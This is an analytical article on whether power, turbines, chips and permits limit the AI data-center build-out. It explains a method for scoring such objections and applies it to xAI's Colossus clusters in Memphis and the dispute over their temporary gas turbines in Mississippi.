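# Physical-constraint objections to the AI build-out and how they fared

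## What a physical-constraint objection claims and how to score it

A physical-constraint objection to the AI build-out is the argument that a planned or forecast amount of computing cannot be ready on time because some physical input will run short. The input may be electricity, the turbines that generate it, the chips themselves or a permit. Analysts have raised such objections since 2023 against the plans of AI companies and the scenarios of forecasters. Meanwhile, the record for the electricity available to the computers at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to *AI energy use* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Some of the objections proved right, and later events made others outdated. In a few cases, builders ran into the limit that analysts had named but still got their computing.

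Telling these outcomes apart takes some knowledge of what a large AI site needs and how analysts turn a plan into a number that a utility or factory can or cannot meet.

### From the chip to the power plant

An AI cluster is a large group of chips that work together on one job, such as training a model. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the usual standard for comparison is the H100, made by the American company NVIDIA. A server holds several GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers sit in racks connected by switches and cables. Builders pack the racks tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly, which concentrates the heat. A rack of 72 recent NVIDIA GPUs draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center draws, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove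 heat that concentrated, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside the building.

Power plants supply the site through transmission lines and a substation near the building, which connects it to the high-voltage grid. Some developers shorten this chain with behind-the-meter power, which is generated on the customer's side of the utility meter, usually on or beside the site. There are usually also rows of diesel generators near the building in case the main supply fails. Backup generators and gas turbines both need an air-quality permit, and local authorities also rule on buildings and water.

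Each link has its own lead time, the time from ordering equipment or a grid connection to having it in service. A typical data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to the data firm Sightline Climate, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The three leading makers of gas turbines report lead times of several years, according to Martos (2026) of Global Energy Monitor. Interconnection is the study, approval and construction needed to join a large user or a power plant to the grid. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), a notice from the Memphis utility, lists the steps for one large customer: an impact study, transmission upgrades, a new substation and a vote by the board of the regional power supplier. Developers in some American regions wait as long as seven years to bring a large site online, according to *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by Majkut, Garcia and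 Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Power plants also wait in a queue to connect to the grid. Those that opened in the United States in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to operating commercially, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research cited by Fortune (2026), while data center companies typically ask for power within two. Much of the work on different links can happen at the same time, so the slowest link sets the opening date. Most physical-constraint objections are claims about which link will be slowest.

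### IT power and facility power

Power is a rate, measured in watts. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Fortune says a gigawatt meets the demand of 750,000 American homes, while Axios says about a million, because they assume different amounts of power per home. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 100 MW for ten hours uses 1,000 megawatt-hours.

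The size of a data center can refer to at least three numbers, including IT power and facility power. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, including network switches and storage. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which operators usually report as an annual average. The ratio at full load matters more for sizing a grid connection, and it is a little higher because cooling equipment works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of AI sites, assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Those values fit the industry's reports. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an annual average of 1.52 across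 all the facilities in its survey, 1.36 when facilities are weighted by size, and 1.3 or lower for the newest.

The third number is the grid capacity that a developer requests, which includes a margin for redundancy and maintenance. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley Lab study, notes that people use "power capacity" both for this request and for the computing load a building can serve. It estimates that data centers use only about half of the interconnection capacity they hold, though it adds that the documentation is poor. An analyst who compares one company's requested capacity with another's IT power can therefore be off by a factor of two or more, even if there is no shortage.

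### A worked audit

A constraint audit works out the power, chips, equipment and building time that a forecast implies, then compares them with what suppliers can deliver by the forecast date.

NVIDIA rates the chip at up to 700 watts, which makes 70 MW for the chips alone, only half of what the computers need. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a June 2024 analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, adds about 575 watts per GPU for the rest of the server. The total of 1,275 watts matches NVIDIA's specification sheet for its own eight-GPU server, which draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. Patel and Nishball then added roughly 10% for switches, storage and other machines outside the GPU servers. Multiplying this IT power by the peak PUE gives the facility power.

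| What the figure includes | Watts per GPU | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | 700 | 70 MW |
| The whole server | 1,275 | 127.5 MW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | about 1,400 | about 140 MW |
| The whole site, PUE of 1.25 | about 1,750 | about 175 MW |
| The whole site, PUE of 1.4 | about 1,960 | about 196 MW |

So the plan needs about 140 MW for the computers and about 175 MW for the whole site if it is efficient, or somewhat more if it isn't. Patel and Nishball round the IT power up to 150 MW. Their estimate of annual consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours, is equivalent to a steady 181 MW for the whole site. Epoch AI's multipliers for NVIDIA's later GB200 systems give a similar result. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the facility, or 2.44 in all. Applied to the 70 MW for the chips here, that gives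 171 MW. All of these figures are ceilings because, as Epoch AI points out in an estimate of the power needs of all AI chips, a chip's rating is its maximum draw, and actual consumption varies with the work.

On the supply side, suppose the site has 8 MW of grid power. DatacenterDynamics reported that figure for the Memphis factory where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the cluster that these numbers describe. At 1,750 watts per GPU, 8 MW runs fewer than 5,000 of the 100,000 chips. Even on the most favorable reading, the shortfall is more than 130 MW. If a new connection of that size normally takes years, the auditor concludes that the full cluster cannot run on grid power within, say, twelve months.

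The demand side of such an audit is hard to get badly wrong. It rests on specification sheets and a few ratios, and the plausible values for an H100 site all lie within about a third of one another. The supply side is much less certain because the analyst has to list every way the power could arrive, and it is easy to miss some.

### Announced, under construction, operating

Auditing a whole country or industry also requires deciding what counts as planned capacity. Announced capacity may be no more than a press release, capacity under construction has crews and equipment on site, and operating capacity is drawing power and computing. People often add the three together, even though developers miss the first date they give for most announced capacity.

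Much of the capacity that developers propose is never built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 proposals for sites above 100 MW. Its analysts expect developers to build half of them, and half of those to reach their intended size, so about a quarter of the planned power would be used. That estimate leaves out the power used by sites that are built smaller than planned, so the true share could be higher. Power plants show the same pattern. Martos counts 189 GW of American gas-fired capacity in development to serve data centers directly, of which 16.9 GW, about 9%, is under construction.

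Showing that most announced sites will be late does not show that a forecast will fail, since the forecaster may have already discounted the announcements. Announcing a gigawatt of capacity, or even roofing the buildings for it, does not refute an objection either, because capacity counts only once it is operating, and sites come online in stages over months or years.

Outsiders can follow those stages only roughly. Epoch AI buys satellite images, counts the cooling units around a building, multiplies by the capacity of each unit and divides by an overhead factor to get IT power. About 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value, by its own analysis. A site estimated at 700 MW might therefore be anywhere from 500 to 980 MW, and satellite images alone are not enough to settle a dispute over whether such a site has reached a gigawatt.

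### Quantity, route and date

Any objection precise enough to check has three parts: how much of a resource a project needs, how that resource must be supplied, and the earliest it could arrive. In the worked example, the objection is that the project needs at least 140 MW of power, can get it only through a larger connection to the local grid, and would have to wait at least twelve months for it. An analyst can be right about two of these parts and wrong about the third.

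The quantity can be wrong because the builder needs less than the analyst assumed. Forecasts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing a site's peak 8-bit operations per second by 1.979 × 10^15, the figure for one H100. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents may need less than the 140 MW that 100,000 H100s would require, since newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year, so the same computing would need about half the power after two years. A builder can also accept an interruptible supply. If the site agrees to cut its load sharply for the 1% to 5% of the time when grid demand peaks, the utility may be able to serve it without building for that peak.

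A failed prediction is harder to notice when the analyst missed another route, because the description of the examined route may still be accurate. The wait for a grid connection can be as long as the analyst wrote, but the developer can install generators beside the building. Buyers who face a long wait for large turbines can turn to smaller engines that factories deliver sooner. Martos found that engine capacity in development for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026. Those are plans, most of them at an early stage, but they show how fast buyers look for alternatives once a queue forms.

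The predicted date can be too late, because lead times are mostly averages or medians over past projects, and a customer who pays for the substation or buys a site with equipment already in place may finish sooner. The date can also be too early if it counts only the 12 to 18 months needed to put up a building and the project still lacks land. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, another SemiAnalysis study (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), reports that it can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data center.

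### Four verdicts and two rules

Once the date has passed, four verdicts cover most outcomes. Suppose a developer promises a 200 MW site for January 2031. In January 2030, an analyst replies that the site cannot run at full size before 2033 because the utility needs three years to build a substation.

- Outpaced: the quantity arrived by the date the objection ruled out, through the route the analyst examined. The utility finishes the substation in eleven months and the site opens on time.
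- Bypassed: the named limit stayed in force, but builders reached the quantity by another route. The substation takes three years, and the site opens on time with 200 MW of gas engines in the yard.
- Held: the quantity did not arrive by the date, for the reason the analyst gave. The site sits nearly idle until the substation opens in 2033.
- Held in part: the quantity came later than promised but sooner than the objection allowed. The substation takes two years and the site reaches 200 MW in January 2032.

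The last verdict needs a condition, because a site that opens in 2032 has also beaten the analyst's date. The verdict for that site depends on what caused the lost year. If the site was waiting for its substation, the analyst named the right obstacle but overestimated it, and the objection held in part. If the substation was ready and a flood caused the delay, the delay doesn't support the objection, and the verdict is "outpaced". Likewise, if a site never opens because its lender withdrew, that doesn't make an objection about substations hold.

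To be scored fairly, an objection must also have been on record before the outcome, and it must be specific. After a delay, it is easy to find someone who says power was always going to be the problem, while doubters are hard to find after a success. A remark that electricity "will be a bottleneck", with no quantity or date, is compatible with almost any outcome.

The second rule is to score an objection against the date it ruled out, not the date a company announced. Developers have reasons to promise early dates, and missing one shows only that the promise was optimistic. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe an example in New Jersey, where the developer DataOne was building a data center for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 DataOne aimed to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Late equipment and slow installation pushed completion to January or February 2026 by their estimate, ten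 or eleven months after the start, which they still call very fast by industry standards. A March 2025 objection that four months was impossible would have been right, but an objection that the site could not have 50 MW before 2027 would have been wrong, and the missed deadline would not support it.

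## The first Colossus cluster in Memphis, 2024

The 100,000-chip plan in the worked audit came from a real project, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, which the company built to train its chatbot Grok. On 2 September 2024, Musk posted that his team had brought the cluster online over the weekend, after 122 days "from start to finish" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). According to Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, the project became the AI industry's benchmark for speed. It also complicates audits of physical limits, because xAI ran all 100,000 chips that September, months before the full grid connection was ready.

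### An empty factory with gas and water

xAI did not put up a building. By Musk's account, the company had heard estimates of as much as two years for a new data center. It looked for a vacant factory instead and reportedly considered eight locations, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The one it chose was a 750,000-square-foot plant that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2022, as Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk's xAI data center adding to Memphis air quality problems* describes it. Tennessee had supported its construction with a $97 million grant in 2010, MLGW notes.

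The plant stood in an industrial park that already had heavy utility connections. *xAi Project Quick Facts*, a fact sheet from the Memphis utility MLGW, lists a 20-inch water main with room for another million gallons a day, a 16-inch gas main and the substation that had served Electrolux. The gas main mattered most because it could feed generators. A 1.1 GW gas-fired power plant stands across the street, according to notes on the cluster by Lockwood, a researcher who documents supercomputers. It belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that generates the power MLGW distributes. The site therefore had plenty of generation nearby but lacked a substation and a line that could carry a large load.

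xAI divided the factory into four halls of 25,000 chips each. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, describes the equipment after a tour of the site. Supermicro, which supplied about half the racks, paid for the tour, and Musk's team reviewed the footage, so the account is more useful on hardware than on whether the project went smoothly. Each rack holds 64 GPUs in eight servers, with its own pumps and heat exchanger at the bottom. Fans blow the heat that the liquid does not collect through a radiator in the rear door. The rack therefore adds almost no heat to the room, which spared xAI from fitting the old factory with massive air handlers. Filling the halls took about 1,560 racks. Dell supplied the other half, according to Lockwood, so xAI did not depend on one company to assemble all of them.

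NVIDIA's press release, which TechPowerUp reprinted, says that the building and the computer together took 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Training can begin on a fraction of a cluster, so the 19 days are only the time xAI took to get some racks working. The last racks may have come weeks later.

### What the 122 days measure

Counting back 122 days from the weekend of Musk's announcement gives the first days of May 2024, which fits the May groundbreaking in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. Hetzner writes that xAI selected the site only in June, which is hard to reconcile with a May groundbreaking unless the June date refers to the public announcement.

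The count leaves out the search for a site and most of the wait for chips. Surrett and Hardiman, in *XAI supercomputer to turn on mid-August*, reported that summer that all 100,000 chips had arrived but that workers still had to install them in racks. Hetzner writes that xAI had a head start because it took some of its chips from those NVIDIA had delivered to Tesla, another Musk company.

The count's end date is less clear than its start date because people used "online" for several different stages. Press reports in July described the cluster as online. Surrett and Hardiman's source expected xAI to activate it on 15 August, and Musk's post came two weeks later. None of these dates shows how many chips were running or whether the site had enough power for all of them.

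### Power for the first 100,000 chips

MLGW could supply only 8 MW at first, from the old substation. An upgrade due on 1 August would raise that to 50 MW, and a new 150 MW substation would follow in 2025. These figures come from a map that MLGW showed at a public meeting on 10 August, now in its *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024). The upgrade cost $760,000, according to WREG, a Memphis television station, and mostly consisted of adding circuit breakers.

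xAI filled the gap with mobile gas generators, which arrive on truck trailers and can start once crews connect them to a gas supply and to the site's wiring. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, counted 14 of them in satellite images in late July, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'*. He identified them as 2.5 MW units from a company called VoltaGrid, which made 35 MW in all.

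A month later the fleet's capacity had almost tripled. Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024), in *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, a letter from local campaigners and their lawyers to the county health department, counted at least 18 turbines on 26 August. Fourteen were small turbines of unconfirmed model, and four were 16 MW turbines that could be identified from the edge of the property. Together they could produce about 99 MW. Three more were on the site but did not appear to be running.

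Dividing these supplies by the 1,750 watts per GPU that an efficient site needs at full load gives a rough ceiling for each date.

| Supply | Total | Chips at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Late July: 8 MW grid, 35 MW generators | 43 MW | about 25,000 |
| 26 August: 8 MW grid, 99 MW generators | 107 MW | about 61,000 |
| 26 August: 50 MW grid, 99 MW generators | 149 MW | about 85,000 |
| Needed for the whole cluster | 175 MW | 100,000 |

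The two August rows differ because it is unclear whether xAI ever drew 50 MW from the old substation. MLGW had promised that much for 1 August, but its 2025 update lists only 8 MW from that substation, and Latitude Media also describes the cluster as starting on an 8 MW connection plus turbines. Both rows are based on every working generator running at its full rating, with none in reserve. They may still understate how many chips could run, since chips seldom draw their maximum. Patel put the need at 155 MW, and by that estimate the higher August supply would have been enough for about 96,000 chips.

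So when Musk made his announcement, the site probably could not run every chip at full power, unless xAI had added generators in the final week. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early September that two people with direct knowledge of the chip order and the power supply thought fewer than half were operating, largely because of constraints on power or networking gear. Later that month xAI had all 100,000 running at once, according to unnamed people cited in Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone*. That was nearly five months after groundbreaking, and it is a better date than 2 September for judging claims about whether the cluster could run. It may still be a little generous to xAI, because Lockwood records a rumor that the company did not design the four halls to work as a single system.

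During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together while they exchange results, so the site's power draw jumps and falls within milliseconds. Kennedy writes that these swings strained the installation enough that the team put Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, between the power supply and the computers to absorb them. Because batteries store energy rather than generate it, they did not add to the totals in the table. They later helped xAI get its grid connection.

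### The grid connection and the second 100,000 chips

According to MLGW's fact sheet, the 150 MW connection required TVA's approval, a new substation, $1.7 million of work on a transmission line, and a promise from xAI to cut its consumption when the grid was short of power. xAI paid for the upgrades, which cost little compared with a cluster worth billions of dollars, but it could not pay to avoid the studies and the board vote, which took months.

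TVA's board approved the power agreement in November 2024. Its chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said that xAI had committed to install Megapacks and show that it could reduce its load within 30 minutes of a request (Louisville Public Media, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*, 2024). *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty 'Colossus'* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the connection was still not in service on 7 January 2025. MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025), dated 5 May, reported that xAI was receiving the full 150 MW. The grid connection therefore came between three and eight months after all the chips first ran together.

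By then xAI had doubled the cluster. The company says the second 100,000 chips took 92 days, but its timeline shows 276 days from groundbreaking to the full 200,000 in February 2025. The two construction periods, 122 and 92 days, add up to only 214. The remaining two months presumably fell between them, so the expansion finished about 154 days after the first phase. The chip count is also a little uncertain, since xAI's page gives both 200,000 and 180,000.

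The larger cluster still depended on generators. *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Musk put its power at about 250 MW at the February launch. MLGW had agreed to supply only 150 MW, and a second 150 MW was still waiting for TVA's approval in 2025. Scientific American reports that environmental lawyers who flew over the site in 2025 found 35 turbines operating, when xAI had applied for a permit for only 15.

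### Who doubted it, and when

xAI's website says "We were told it would take 24 months to build" and that the company outpaced "every estimate". Later accounts go further. The website gentic.news, for example, writes that "no one believed the timeline". The doubts that people actually published before September 2024 were fewer and narrower.

The earliest objection came from Oracle, the cloud company that rented chips to xAI. In July 2024 the two companies ended talks about a $10 billion expansion. Peers wrote in *Oracle Loses Out to Musk's Impatience* that Musk wanted the facility "built faster than Oracle thought possible" and that Oracle worried about the lack of power at the chosen location. This is good evidence of real doubt, because a supplier that turns down a schedule risks losing the contract, as Oracle did. But the public account came from unnamed people and included neither the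 date Musk wanted nor the date Oracle thought feasible. xAI had itself been cautious. Musk had said he expected the supercomputer to open by the fall of 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI drops plans for $10bn Oracle Cloud expansion*.

Patel made a more precise objection in July, when Musk's cluster was first said to be running. Tom's Hardware paraphrased his post on X as saying that power made this impossible. The Memphis site drew 7 MW from the grid, enough for about 4,000 GPUs. Another 50 MW could arrive on 1 August at the earliest, and the 150 MW substation would not be finished until the fourth quarter. After seeing the generators in the satellite images, Patel thought 43 MW was enough for one block of 32,000 chips if xAI limited their power, and that 50 MW from the grid would allow a second block. He wrote that xAI needed either to get the substation early or to add more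 generators to reach 100,000 chips.

Patel's initial objection was the closest any expert came to calling Colossus impossible, and he revised it after looking at satellite images. His revised analysis was right. The substation came late, and xAI brought in more generators.

Two other groups argued about the power supply that summer, but neither said the cluster could not run. A coalition of Memphis environmental and community groups (Memphis Coalition 2024) objected on 29 July to TVA serving the site, partly because the load would equal about five percent of MLGW's daily total. MLGW's general counsel (Sink 2024) replied on 1 August that the utility could deliver 150 MW once the upgrades were complete and that it expected no effect on other customers' reliability. In January 2025, discussing a plan to expand to a million chips, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the city council that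 power was "a physics problem, not a political problem". People sometimes quote this stronger remark, but it was not a forecast about the first cluster.

Set against these statements, the case needs a separate verdict for each input.

There is no dated objection about building time to score. The two-year estimate has no named author, and xAI published it after the fact. If someone did give that estimate in early 2024, it was for construction from scratch, whereas xAI reused a factory. The verdict would then be "bypassed", because reusing a factory does not show that anyone can build a data center in four months. The work inside the factory was still very fast. Installing and connecting 100,000 chips within five months required a large workforce and a design that crews could repeat from rack to rack.

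The grid objection is also classed as "bypassed", and the record is good enough to be confident of that. MLGW said the 150 MW substation would come in 2025, and it did, but xAI used generators to run the cluster in 2024. The chips all ran together only in the last days of September, so xAI gained very little time compared with Patel's fourth-quarter estimate for the substation, but at least three months compared with the date the grid power actually arrived.

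Nobody appears to have argued beforehand that xAI could not get the chips, so there is no prediction to assess here either. The chips were on site by the summer. Part of that speed came from moving chips between Musk's companies, which helped xAI but did not increase the total number of chips.

Another doubt, about networking, arose only after Musk's announcement. The Information wrote in September that no other company had managed to connect 100,000 GPUs to work as one computer. xAI used a version of Ethernet, the standard technology in office networks, that NVIDIA had adapted for AI, and gave each GPU its own 400-gigabit connection. Semafor reported that all the chips were running within weeks.

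### One rich buyer and the whole industry

Someone who expects physical limits to slow AI can accept all this and still argue that it proves little, because the supply of mobile generators in 2024 was limited and Elon Musk's xAI had the money to rent a good share of them. On this view, if every AI company had tried the same thing, most would have failed.

The scale of the industry supports this. Amazon alone added 3.8 GW of data center capacity in twelve months, according to figures from the energy data firm Cleanview that Latitude Media published in 2025. Supplying that much would take about 38 fleets the size of the one at Memphis in August 2024. Latitude Media also reports that the largest cloud companies still named capacity as their limiting factor in every quarterly earnings call. xAI's later behavior also suggests that turbines were scarce. Its temporary turbines left the first Memphis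 site around the time similar ones appeared at its next site, according to a lawyer Scientific American cites. Musk would have had less reason to buy turbines if he could always rent more, but he then spent about $1 billion on a company that owns and operates them, according to a letter from the congressman Frank Pallone (2026). The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports plans to spend another $2 billion on mobile turbines over three years.

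The reply's point about wealth is weaker. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, a three-month delay at a 150 MW site costs about $400 million in revenue, so any operator with customers waiting has a reason to pay for expensive temporary power. Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, told Latitude Media that Colossus "shocked everybody" and that data center companies then pressed their contractors to move faster. But most did not copy xAI's power supply. Wind and solar contracts remained their most common way of buying electricity.

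The reply therefore holds for the industry as a whole. A single fleet of rented generators cannot show that every company will find enough power, because that depends on how quickly factories can make more generators and how many buyers compete for them. But the 2024 objection was about one site, and a single buyer was able to get around it by renting generators. xAI also kept finding more machines. By July 2026, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at the plant that powers its second cluster, according to Scientific American.

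## The second Colossus cluster and its gigawatt claim

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is powered by temporary turbines about a mile away in Mississippi, where state regulators counted 69 in July 2026. In January 2026 Musk announced that it was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but it then had cooling for only about a third of a gigawatt. By mid-June it was close to a gigawatt, having grown much faster than permits and grid connections normally allow.

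### From a warehouse to 946 MW

As in 2024, xAI bought an existing building instead of constructing one. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, date the start of the project to 7 March 2025, when the company acquired a million-square-foot warehouse and 100 adjacent acres. By 22 August they counted 119 chillers outside, or roughly 200 MW of cooling. By their account, xAI reached this point in six months, compared with 15 months for Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI.

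Chillers show that a building is nearly ready, but chips may not be running in it yet. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated log of the site, puts the first working cluster in October.

| Date | State of the site | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers in place, turbines not fully connected | none yet |
| 19 October 2025 | First 110,000 chips | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | Same chips, more cooling under construction | 239 MW |
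| 6 April 2026 | 110,000 more chips | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 220,000 more chips | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW |

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, says in the filing for its stock-market listing that it brought Colossus 2 online in 91 days, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, a newsletter on the filing. But 226 days passed between the purchase of the warehouse and 19 October. The company probably started counting when the racks arrived, since 91 days before that date falls in late July, and Musk showed the first racks that month.

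### The gigawatt claim

On 17 January 2026 Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised 1.5 GW in April. Epoch AI replied two days later, as 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports. Satellite images showed about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run xAI's advertised 550,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

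Musk appears to have announced the power of the full planned cluster when about a fifth of it was running. SpaceX's filing puts the first 110,000 chips at about 210 MW, or 1.9 kilowatts each including their share of the server. At that rate, the advertised 550,000 chips would need 1.05 GW. The filing, made months after Musk's post, also contradicts his claim, since it gives about 1.0 GW for both Colossus sites combined.

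The accuracy of Epoch AI's forecast depends on whether it meant facility power or IT power. Epoch AI's hub tracked facility power at the time, as *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site's facility power rose from about 690 MW in the April image to about 1,320 MW in the June image, so it passed a gigawatt between the two, which fits the forecast of May. The site's IT power was still just short of a gigawatt in November. Neither measure had reached the 1.5 GW that Musk promised for April.

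Colossus 2 led Epoch AI's ranking of operating sites in September 2026, but in the November edition of *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic is ahead with 1,037 MW. The gap is much smaller than the error in either estimate. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity of any site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because it gets more computing from each watt.

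### How to measure a data center from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of a site's cooling equipment gives a fair idea of how much power its chips can draw. At a modern AI site, most of that equipment stands outdoors. An air-cooled chiller looks from above like a long box with rows of fans. Epoch AI estimates a unit's capacity from features such as the number of fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. To get IT power, the analyst multiplies this capacity by the number of units and divides by a cooling overhead, since power supplies and lighting also give off heat.

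The 119 chillers counted in August 2025 could remove about 200 MW of heat, or 1.7 MW each. The ratio of this cooling capacity to IT power must be more than 1, because the chillers also cool equipment other than computers, and less than the peak PUE of 1.4, because PUE also includes the power the chillers use. IT power was therefore between 143 and 200 MW.

Based on SpaceX's chip count, the servers need 210 MW, or 239 MW with Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.14 for other computing equipment. The August chillers could not have handled that load, so xAI must have added cooling before it ran the first cluster at full power. Epoch AI judged that the equipment in the October image was consistent with the full number.

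A count of GB200s is ambiguous because NVIDIA uses the name for a module that holds two GPUs, while people in the industry often use it for a single GPU. If SpaceX had meant modules, the site would have had 220,000 GPUs with less than a kilowatt of power each. A rack of 72 GPUs draws over 100 kilowatts, or at least 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, so SpaceX must have meant single GPUs.

Estimates from cooling equipment have larger errors. Depending on how the operator runs it, a chiller can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts. Epoch AI's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the values it could check them against, though it tuned the model partly on those values. Mistaking one type of cooler for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an impossible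 figure for a building of that size. Images also don't show whether installed equipment is running, so analysts sometimes use drones with thermal cameras.

The 946 MW estimate is not fully independent of the company, because it multiplies the server power in SpaceX's filing, about 830 MW in all, by 1.14. Checks based on the cooling equipment and the turbines give about 850 MW and 900 MW respectively. Both are within about 10% of the company's figure, which is good agreement for this kind of work. Outsiders can repeat Epoch AI's calculation because it publishes its method, whereas SemiAnalysis sells its model to clients, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

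### A power plant across the state line

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues noticed that the August 2025 image showed cooling for 200 MW but neither a substation nor turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association, had said in May that xAI would not install turbines for the project in Memphis, where residents were already fighting the ones at the first cluster. xAI instead put them in Southaven, Mississippi, where it bought a former Duke Energy power plant in mid-2025. It ran power lines across the border to the warehouse, with Megapacks at the Memphis end.

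Epoch AI suggests that xAI chose Mississippi "possibly to secure faster approval", and approval came quickly. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the plant, reconstructs the dates from public records. An xAI executive told the state's environmental regulator of the plan on 25 July 2025. Four days later the regulator replied in two paragraphs that the turbines needed no permit. It called them mobile because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and temporary because each would be there for less than twelve months. xAI had begun installing them by 1 August.

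Most of the turbines came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents them out. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of the 1,700 MW that Solaris had on order. Southaven had 18 turbines by the end of August 2025, 27 by December and 33 by mid-April 2026. By June it had 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

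Meanwhile, on 22 August 2025, the company applied for an ordinary permit for a permanent plant on the same land. Nobody spoke in favor at the public hearing in February, according to *Primary documents*, an unsigned online compilation, but the state's permit board approved the plant unanimously on 10 March 2026. The permit covers 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW and requires pollution controls, but it does not cover the temporary fleet.

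### The argument over "mobile" turbines

The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a large new source of air pollution. Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources but do not define them, so the NAACP uses the federal definition, which covers motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines, such as the generator on a building site. The turbines do not propel themselves or carry anything, so they are neither kind of vehicle. They are not nonroad engines either, because that category excludes engines subject to the federal emission standards for new stationary sources, and gas turbines of this size are subject to those standards. On this reading, mounting the turbines on trailers does not exempt them, and neither does planning to remove them later, because the Act has no exemption for large temporary sources.

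The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) strengthened the argument on 15 January 2026, when it published new standards for gas turbines. It wrote that a turbine may be "mounted on a vehicle (or trailer) for portability and still be considered stationary". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that the parties may still dispute whether a rule about emission standards settles who needs a permit before building. Thermal drone footage shows some of xAI's turbines still running nearly two weeks after the rule, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP.

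xAI's best defense is that it asked the regulator first and did what the regulator allowed. That may count for something when a court sets a penalty. It is weaker as an answer to the question of whether the Act required a permit, since states run their permit programs under federal rules.

### Pollution from the Southaven plant

The turbines emit fine particles, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form smog. An engineer working for the plaintiffs calculated that the 27 turbines present in December 2025, with a total capacity of 495 MW, could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The figure for the 33 turbines in place by April was 2,508 tons. After more turbines were added, the plaintiffs alleged more than 5,000 tons, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

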